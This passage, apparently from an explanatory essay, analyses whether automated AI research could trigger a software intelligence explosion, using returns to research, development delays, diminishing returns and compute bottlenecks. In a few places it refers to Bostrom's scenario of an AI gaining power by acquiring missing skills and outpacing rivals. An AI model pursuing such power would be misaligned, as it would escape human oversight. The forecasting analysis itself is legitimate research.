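The same assumptions give a formula for how the doubling time changes. Let *W* be the total research effort to date. By the definition of *r*, efficiency is proportional to *W*^*r*, so to double efficiency, *W* must grow by a factor of *m* = 2^(1/*r*).

Suppose *W* starts at 100. It must reach 100*m* for the first doubling of efficiency and 100*m*² for the second. The first doubling takes 100(*m* − 1) units of work and the second takes 100*m*(*m* − 1), which is *m* times as much. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers has doubled. If they lose nothing by working in parallel, the second doubling takes *m*/2 times as long as the first, and the same ratio applies to every later pair. Each doubling therefore takes

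2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The ratio is 0.89 if *r* is 1.2, and 1.35 if *r* is 0.7. The table follows five doublings, which together make efficiency 32 times as high, when the first takes 100 days.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 135 days | 100 days | 89 days |
| Third | 181 days | 100 days | 79 days |
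| Fourth | 244 days | 100 days | 71 days |
| Fifth | 328 days | 100 days | 63 days |
| Total | 988 days | 500 days | 402 days |

With an *r* of 1.2, the acceleration is gentle at first. The doubling time halves only after efficiency has doubled six times, a 64-fold increase. But the doubling times keep shrinking, and their total approaches about 917 days, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. A project with an *r* of 0.7 would still be working on its fifth doubling by then.

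Losses from parallel work bring both ratios closer to 1. The general formula is 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)). If λ = 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.94 when *r* = 1.2 and 1.16 when *r* = 0.7. The threshold stays at *r* = 1, but progress accelerates less above it and slows down less below it.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that every doubling of cumulative research produces the same number of doublings in efficiency. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by analogy with manufacturing, where costs often fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as they have for decades with solar panels and transistors. But manufacturers also learn from practice, which is different from research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that most of their evidence is indirect and that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis. They also expect *r* to fall as AI software approaches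 the physical limits of a fixed stock of hardware, though they don't know how soon.

### Adding delay

In the models so far, a discovery helps with research as soon as someone makes it. In practice, a company has to test the discovery, train a new AI model with it and start using that model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay to a mathematical model of a single AI research system, which may include human researchers.

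Burtsev considers a small extra gain in AI research capability and asks whether it leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next development cycle. His answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* / σ.

The recursive gain, *a*, is how much a small step in capability would raise later research productivity if the company could use the step's full benefit. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this benefit, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardening, σ, is how much the same step makes further progress harder.

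Suppose a small step in capability could make research 5 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next generation of AI. Research then becomes 3 per cent more productive. If the step also makes further progress 2 per cent harder, *R* is 3/2, or 1.5. The gain outweighs the added difficulty, so the step's effects grow from one cycle to the next. If only 20 per cent of the benefit got through, the gain would be 1 per cent, *R* would be 0.5, and the effects would fade.

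Operational closure is separate from how independently the AI works, so a company that checks and adopts its AI's ideas quickly can have high closure even with people involved at every stage. Closure can also be low when the AI is fully autonomous, if most of its ideas fail their tests or are too dangerous to run.

Burtsev notes that his condition, *R* > 1, closely resembles the one from Cunningham and colleagues. If we measure capability by the logarithm of efficiency, σ corresponds to 1 − φ and χ*a* corresponds to λ*sq*, so *R* is the same ratio as the product of their three terms.

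Delay doesn't change whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can compound. Let τ be the time in years before an improvement in capability returns as higher research productivity. However fast research runs, an extra gain can at most multiply by *R* once per cycle, so its growth rate can't exceed

ln(*R*) / τ,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *R* is 1.5 and the development cycle takes six months, the limit is 0.405 / 0.5, or about 0.81 per year. A quantity growing at that rate takes about ten months to double. The same result comes from counting cycles, because a gain of 1 becomes 1.5 after six months and 2.25 after twelve, passing 2 at around ten months.

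At lower research speeds, the doubling takes longer. If *R* is 1.5, the development cycle takes six months and progress gets harder at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of about 28 months. Making research ten times as fast reduces this to about 12 months, but no increase in research speed can bring it below ten months. Halving the development cycle to three months would lower that limit to about five months.

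The limit applies to a gain above the existing trend, not to total capability. If a discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, that lead takes at least ten months to double. The company's overall capability could grow much faster, for instance if it is also hiring people and buying chips.

Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay, and nobody has measured it. The delay may shrink as AI improves. Eth and Davidson point out that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a new method made training 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But efficiency used to shorten training can't also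 be used to increase capability, so they expect acceleration to be weaker than it would be without the delay. They cite an estimate that training delays would make the time from automated research to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

### Why full automation may not lead to acceleration

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even if an AI does all the research, each improvement can make the next one too hard.

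Automation can raise research effort enormously in one step. If effort grew tenfold overnight, with no loss from parallel work, efficiency would immediately grow ten times as fast. Growth would then speed up from this new rate if the product of the three responses were above 1, and slow down if it were below 1.

Eth and Davidson suggest that automation might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one month, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. If *r* were 0.7, the four doublings after that first one-month doubling would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become roughly 30 times as good within a year, and progress would keep slowing after that. Full automation might therefore bring an AI company one year of very rapid progress, followed by several slower years.

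The condition doesn't require full automation either. Progress could accelerate even if people still did some of the work, as long as each gain in AI capability added enough to total research effort. The acceleration would last until the human part of the work became the bottleneck.

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could also become part of a larger loop that can. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other research sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time.

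Their result depends on feedback from outside AI software. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of advanced AI, similarly conclude that automating research in general would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. In the models they review, fully automating production has a more dependable effect, because machines could then build more machines.

### Why fast progress may not show acceleration

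Progress can be extremely fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Each doubling takes about 8 per cent longer than the one before, but AI software would still double about 30 times in the first year, making it around a billion times as good. At their estimate of the current pace, including growth in hardware, the same gain would take about five years.

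Progress can also stay fast indefinitely if outside inputs keep growing. If a company tripled its research effort every year and *r* was 0.7, efficiency would rise about 2.2-fold a year. This growth would be steadily exponential, but it would slow as soon as the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the basic training performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. But AI companies also added many researchers and chips over those years, so the figure doesn't show how fast efficiency would have grown without them.

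The feedback loop can speed up progress even below the threshold for sustaining itself. Burtsev simulated development on a scale from 0, for current AI, to 1, for the limit of the current approach. The simulated AI took 96 years to reach 0.8 without feedback and 74 years in a scenario with weak feedback, where *R* never rose above about 0.2. Progress was faster because the gains added up, even though each one faded over later cycles.

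A system can also cross the threshold without any visible jump. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, *R* rose just above 1 when capability reached about 10% of its limit, peaked at around 1.06, and fell below 1 again at about 30%, as progress became harder. This brief crossing would have been hard to spot, yet the simulated AI reached 80% of the limit after only 25 years. The dates are illustrative because Burtsev had no measurements of the recursive gain, operational closure or frontier hardening, and chose their values to show different patterns.

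A rising benchmark score can't show whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. Burtsev argues that researchers would have to measure, over several development cycles, how much each improvement in AI helps with later research and how much harder further progress has become. A company might compare how quickly the same research team makes progress with successive models, using a fixed amount of compute. It would still have to work out how much of any change in speed came from the new model and how much from the research getting harder.

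## Diminishing returns to research

Computer chips are the best-known case of research getting harder as a field advances. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists compared this growth with the research behind it. They divided the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. They then calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of transistor numbers by this number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the growth rate stayed about the same while the estimated number of researchers rose about eighteen-fold, so research productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level.

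### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this finding to argue that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and shrewder, so each catch takes longer. Other fields show the same pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth rate of crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

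An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is only about 6.5 per cent a year. Thorstad argues that small declines compound, and an AI that improves itself would have to go through many cycles of research. If each cycle made research 5 per cent less productive, productivity would have fallen by 40 per cent after 10 cycles and by 92 per cent after 50.

Thorstad also argues that the claim needs unusually strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that we should initially consider it improbable, and that its advocates therefore need to give many excellent reasons to expect it, beyond showing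 that it is physically possible.

A record of fast growth would not be enough either, because fast growth often slows down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Harder discoveries, more researchers

Thorstad's critics reply that research can accelerate even as discoveries get harder, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. In the earlier example, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the eleventh takes about 58 times as many as the first. But by then there are 1,024 times as many AIs to write them, so the eleventh doubling happens about 18 times as fast as the first.

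Moore's law is an example of a high return to research. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, the kind used for AI, between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both estimates may be somewhat too high.

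A steep fall in research productivity therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration. But chips did not design their successors. The chip industry hired more researchers with money from outside the laboratory, whereas a software feedback loop has to produce its own. The population example also still applies, because *r* can be above 1 today and fall below it later.

How long *r* has to stay above 1 depends on the conclusion being drawn. Building an AI as far above people as people are above mice would presumably take many doublings. Bostrom's route to power might take far fewer, since the AI only has to acquire the skills it lacks and pull ahead of its rivals. If fitting a few years of ordinary progress into one year would be enough for that, the claim is less extraordinary than the one Thorstad attacks and needs less evidence.

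In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked how much extra ability a mind gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He argued that the returns are high, and took much of his evidence from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have science and cities. Natural selection produced this difference blindly in a few million years, and it does not seem to have needed vastly more time for each successive improvement. Yudkowsky concluded that returns to better cognitive design did not diminish sharply over this range.

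This is some evidence that minds slightly better than ours aren't much harder to build than ours. But competition among early humans may have made intelligence more and more useful. Natural selection for it would then have grown stronger over time, and the returns could still have been diminishing. Evolution is also weak evidence about how many discoveries remain for people who design neural networks. Yudkowsky also drew on the history of chess programs and economic growth, and his forecast was very wide. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

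### Estimates for software and AI

Measurements of *r* for software are more direct evidence. They require two records, one of how much more efficient the software became and one of how much research went into it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Eth and Davidson report central values for five areas:

| Area | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
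| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

The most relevant of these to modern AI is image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The estimated return to research in this field has a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Suppose AI did all the research and lost nothing by working in parallel. At the bottom of the range, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the one before, while at the top it would take a third less time. The data are therefore compatible with progress either petering out or accelerating explosively.

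The range doesn't cover every source of error. The estimate for image recognition measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it would be wrong if their average ability changed. It also covers only the efficiency of training a system, not of running it. For language models, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that *r* was as high or higher.

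Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. On problems with large amounts of data, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Research effort is harder to measure, but between 1970 and 2014 the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about twelvefold, and the number of computer science degrees grew twenty- to twenty-five-fold, or about 7 per cent a year. This gives an *r* of about 4. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

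They then raise their estimates to include gains that training efficiency does not capture, such as new capabilities and better ways of prompting a finished model. This gives an *r* of about 1 to 4. When they account for hardware that no longer grows, the range falls to about 0.5 to 2, which includes the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1 by a different method. They compare an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year with the growth in research effort, which they define to include chips as well as people. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also tripled each year. The result is sensitive to the efficiency estimate. They also list a more recent estimate, covering every stage of building a model, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the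 same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, began with the estimate for image recognition and adjusted it step by step to describe a company whose research AI has fully automated:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
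| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't keep finding methods suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. A company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model, and Forethought had to judge how many doublings in the number of copies of the old model would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Forethought chose 2, which doubled *r*.

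For the fourth adjustment, Forethought multiplied *r* by 9/16 because OpenAI found that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 9 months. For the last adjustment, Forethought assumed that *r* falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement in software until it reaches zero at the limit.

Without the credit for more capable AI, *r* would probably be below 1. In an appendix, Forethought counts only the ability to run more copies and estimates *r* at 1 to 2, before any reductions for fixed hardware. If the table's two hardware reductions applied equally here, they would lower this to about 0.4 to 0.8. So whether progress accelerates could depend on how much more useful a better AI researcher is than a larger number of ordinary ones, which nobody has measured well.

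Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and gave a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

### How much progress in a year

Forethought then simulated what would happen after full automation if the company's compute stayed constant. It estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A "year of progress" means the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

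The simulation has four main inputs, and Forethought drew their values at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of research speed to more parallel AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

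The initial speed-up is the immediate effect of automation. Forethought imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that together they do 900 times as much mental work. Five AI researchers surveyed thought this would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, software would improve about 10 times as fast. A simple economic model gave 15 times, and asking about each source of improvement separately gave 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest discoveries.

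The last input accounts for duplicated work among researchers and for progress that comes from experiments rather than thinking. At its median value, doubling the number of AI researchers makes software improve only about 1.23 times as fast. With that median and an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

The headline probabilities depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, which fit into one year if software improves six times as fast as before, without accelerating further. Forethought's range gives equal weight to each doubling between 2 and 32, so the initial speed-up has about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 6. It has about a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 20, which would be enough for ten years of overall progress in one. The model's results are almost the same,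 at 57 and 18 per cent, so the simulations in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows down or meets a limit must roughly cancel out.

This makes the forecast of three years of progress in one less dependent on *r* than it first appears. Someone who accepts Thorstad's view of diminishing returns could still expect such a year if full automation boosted research enough. But the forecast also relies on survey answers about an AI workforce that nobody had used, and it assumes that people never stop the process to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. OpenAI stopped for such checks in 2026, with far less capable AI.

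When Forethought simulated a gradual build-up to full automation, the probability of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, at 59 per cent. The probability of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because this version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

### The distance to the limits

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. To estimate how much room is left, Forethought compared AI with human learning. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate all AI research took 10²⁸ operations to train, it would be about 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought allowed for a gap of between 100 and 1,000,000 times.

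Human learning has its own inefficiencies. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if we count one per second. By the rules that AI developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, this is far too little data for such a large network. Forethought estimated that a better balance could reduce the necessary computation by a factor of 10 to 100,000. AI could also study only relevant material, learn from better teaching and share what it has learned directly with other copies. It would avoid some biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain.

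Multiplying all these gains together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The effective compute behind leading models, which combines hardware and algorithmic efficiency, had been growing about tenfold a year, so this range amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

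Forethought calls this estimate massively uncertain, and most of its factors are guesses. It acknowledges that such gains would be much larger than any researchers have measured. Epoch AI found a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, but no examples of much larger gains. Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could continue for more than one order of magnitude.

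Progress would stop accelerating long before software reached its limit. In Forethought's model, an *r* that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, that is roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency. Progress would then continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

Even so, the total change could be enormous. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute, or about six years of progress, might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A workforce of 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would become 30 million superhuman ones. That could be enough for the later steps of Bostrom's argument, even though it falls short of the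 near-infinite intelligence that Thorstad considers.

### Growth spurts

All these estimates treat software as a single quantity. But AI may improve some algorithms much faster than others, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in bursts and then stall.

One cause of diminishing returns is a component that AI can't improve. In the earlier example of two processes that each use 50 units of computation, improving one by 1 per cent at first raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once AI has made that process ten times as efficient, the process uses only 5 units out of 55, and a further 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by about 0.09 per cent.

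The feedback loop weakens in the same proportion, so it loses more than 80 per cent of its strength if its other links stay the same. Accelerating progress could stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

The other cause is a low limit on how much improvement is possible. A kernel, a small program for one operation on a chip, can at most double in speed if it already runs at 50 per cent efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. A high *r* measured while AI was improving kernels could therefore be a poor guide to progress once the kernels were nearly perfect.

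### The apple-picking model

Progress could also stall because an AI can find only some of the possible improvements to an algorithm. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. A robot picks cheaply and more quickly than a human but can reach only the lower branches, while the human can reach the top.

Let *b* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let *h* and *a* be the amounts of searching by humans and robots, adjusted for how fast each finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is

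*b* × e^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *b*) × e^(−*h*),

where e is about 2.718. The first term covers the lower branches, where both search, and the second covers the upper branches, where only humans do. However large *a* becomes, the second term stays the same.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, a robot can reach 40 of them, and humans have already picked half of the apples at every height. That leaves 20 low apples and 30 high ones. The robot can pick the 20 low apples, but running it for longer or buying a second robot won't get any of the other 30. The amount of human work that halved the original crop will then halve the remaining 30. The robot has put the project permanently ahead without making the humans any faster.

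A new model is like a taller robot. If it can reach half of the 30 remaining apples, it picks 15 and then stops too. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each generation of AI to produce a one-time jump, although frequent releases could make overall progress look smooth.

They base this on how AI agents performed up to March 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them ground-breaking research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people and AI systems had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training method called Muon, had saved 21 per cent, while two of the AI contributions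 saved about 1 per cent each.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could make as much progress on a well-studied problem as a human professional would in a week, or perhaps a month, before getting stuck. The estimate is a rough interpretation of a few cases, and more capable AI systems have appeared since. Newer agents may find much harder improvements, but the model predicts that they too will get stuck unless they can find every possible improvement.

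The model also challenges the estimates of *r*. Those estimates are based on the work of human researchers, who can look for both shallow and deep improvements. If AI researchers can find only the shallow ones, a million of them may run into diminishing returns much sooner than the human record suggests. The estimates become more relevant once AI can make every kind of discovery that people can, the situation Eth and Davidson consider.

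Recursive self-improvement is still possible before then, because the apples can make the robot taller. Suppose each metre of the tree holds three apples that nobody has picked, and each apple adds half a metre to the next robot's reach. One extra metre of reach yields three apples, which add 1.5 metres to the next robot, which in turn adds 2.25 metres to the one after that. If each metre held only one apple, the gains would shrink from 1 metre to 0.5 and then 0.25. Without human help, progress sustains itself only if

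apples per metre × metres of reach gained per apple > 1.

The number of apples per metre can vary with height, so a run of rapid improvement could stall at a bare stretch of trunk until human researchers found enough of the many apples above it to lift the next robot past the gap. Cunningham and Shetty leave out the possibility that people could help sooner, by making a deep discovery that opens up new shallow ones. Muon, for example, might give agents new details to adjust. They also assume that progress depends only on thinking, which leaves out the time spent waiting for chips to test whether an idea works.

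## Compute as a bottleneck

AI companies use only a small part of their research and development compute to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research and other work such as generating synthetic data. The split is approximate, because Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total compute costs with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

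A software feedback loop adds researchers without adding chips, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop it. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment needs 100 of them for a day. The company can test ten ideas a day, whether it has 50 researchers or 50,000. Better researchers can pick more promising ideas, design smaller tests and abandon failing ones early. But once they do all this as well as possible, adding more or cleverer researchers can't speed up the work. Progress then slows, because each discovery takes more experiments than the last and the company can't run any more per day.

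### How far labour can replace compute

The strength of this objection depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use ε per cent more compute per worker.

Let *L* be research labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, and set both to 1 for today. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

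*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε.

This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, which assumes that ε stays the same however much labour or compute there is. Today's research effort equals 1, so *F* is how many times faster software would improve if researchers lost nothing by working in parallel.

Suppose ε is 0.67, which makes ρ equal to −0.5. If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays at 1, *L*^ρ is 1/√100, or 0.1. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and *F* is 0.55^(−2), or about 3.3. As labour grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, the bracket falls towards 0.5 and *F* approaches 0.5^(−2), or 4, so adding researchers without adding compute could never make software improve more than four times as fast.

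If ε is 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ε is above 1, ρ is positive, so *L*^ρ keeps growing and there is no cap. There is also no cap if ε is exactly 1, because the formula then becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

| Increase in labour | ε = 0.67 | ε = 0.83 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
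| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No cap | No cap |

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the Jones equation and work out when AI researchers on fixed hardware would produce explosive growth, meaning growth to infinity in finite time. Labour and compute again have equal weight in the conditions below. The last column is an example with φ, the effect of past progress on new improvements, set to 0.4 and no loss from parallel work.

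| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | Left side in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.4 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + ½λ > 1 | 0.9 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4 |

So the same rate of diminishing returns can allow explosive growth or rule it out, depending on ε. If ε is below 1, growth is explosive only if φ is above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could have produced it too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. But these conditions are for growth without limit, and with an ε of 0.83, software progress could still become many times faster before it stalled.

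Sceptics have taken their value of ε from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that a software feedback loop would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. With equal weights, an ε of 0.7 caps the speed-up at about five times. Other economic estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives a cap of 2 to 100 times.

### Evidence from four AI companies

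Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data from AI companies. The data covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then looked at how the mix of compute and labour changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

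Of the two models fitted to these data, one measures research compute in operations and the other in near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. If research compute and the largest training runs both grow tenfold, the operations model shows a tenfold increase in research compute, but the experiments model shows none.

The same purchases can then lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the price of an operation halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee. A twofold change in price has led to a fourfold change in the mix, so ε is 2. But suppose the company's largest training runs have meanwhile grown eightfold. A near-frontier experiment now takes eight times as many operations at half the price, so it costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only half as many per employee.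 Measured in experiments, a fourfold change in price has led to a twofold change in the mix, so ε is 0.5.

With the real data, the operations model gave an ε of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The experiments model gave −0.10. A negative ε makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

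The data include only 27 observations, the staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, although the two figures may define training differently. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the results. If the real ratio changed over time, the results of both models could be wrong, especially those of the experiments model, because the assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run never changes.

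The operations model is also sensitive to how compute is priced. In one check in Whitfill and Wu's paper, calculating the price differently lowered ε from 2.58 to 0.89. The margin of error includes 1, so this version can't show whether there is a cap.

Whitfill and Wu did not settle on either model. The operations model uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. The two models differ on whether companies need more experimental compute as their training runs get larger, and the group said this was still unclear.

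*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for better evidence of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

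### Why the bottleneck may be weaker

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that compute could limit a software feedback loop but argues that manufacturing estimates exaggerate the problem. One difficulty is that economists often estimate ε from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, doubling the labour makes research 1.40 times as fast if ε is 0.83 and 1.41 times as fast if ε is 1. This difference would be undetectable in almost any real data, but the lower value caps research at 32 times its original speed, while the higher one implies no cap.

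Estimates of ε also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden influx of workers helps little at first, because there are too few machines for them, but that firms eventually find ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. People could take decades to make this adjustment. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs might make it in days or weeks. But they would have to learn which new methods improved research, and that could also take experiments.

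Forethought also mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AIs run experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that labour can in principle replace compute completely. This substitution would not help a company with a fixed number of chips, because the AIs also run on chips and would use them far less efficiently than an ordinary experiment would.

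A stronger argument is that the manufacturing estimates count only additional workers, whereas AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. If that guess is right, progress could exceed the fivefold cap implied by the manufacturing estimates without any superhuman ability.

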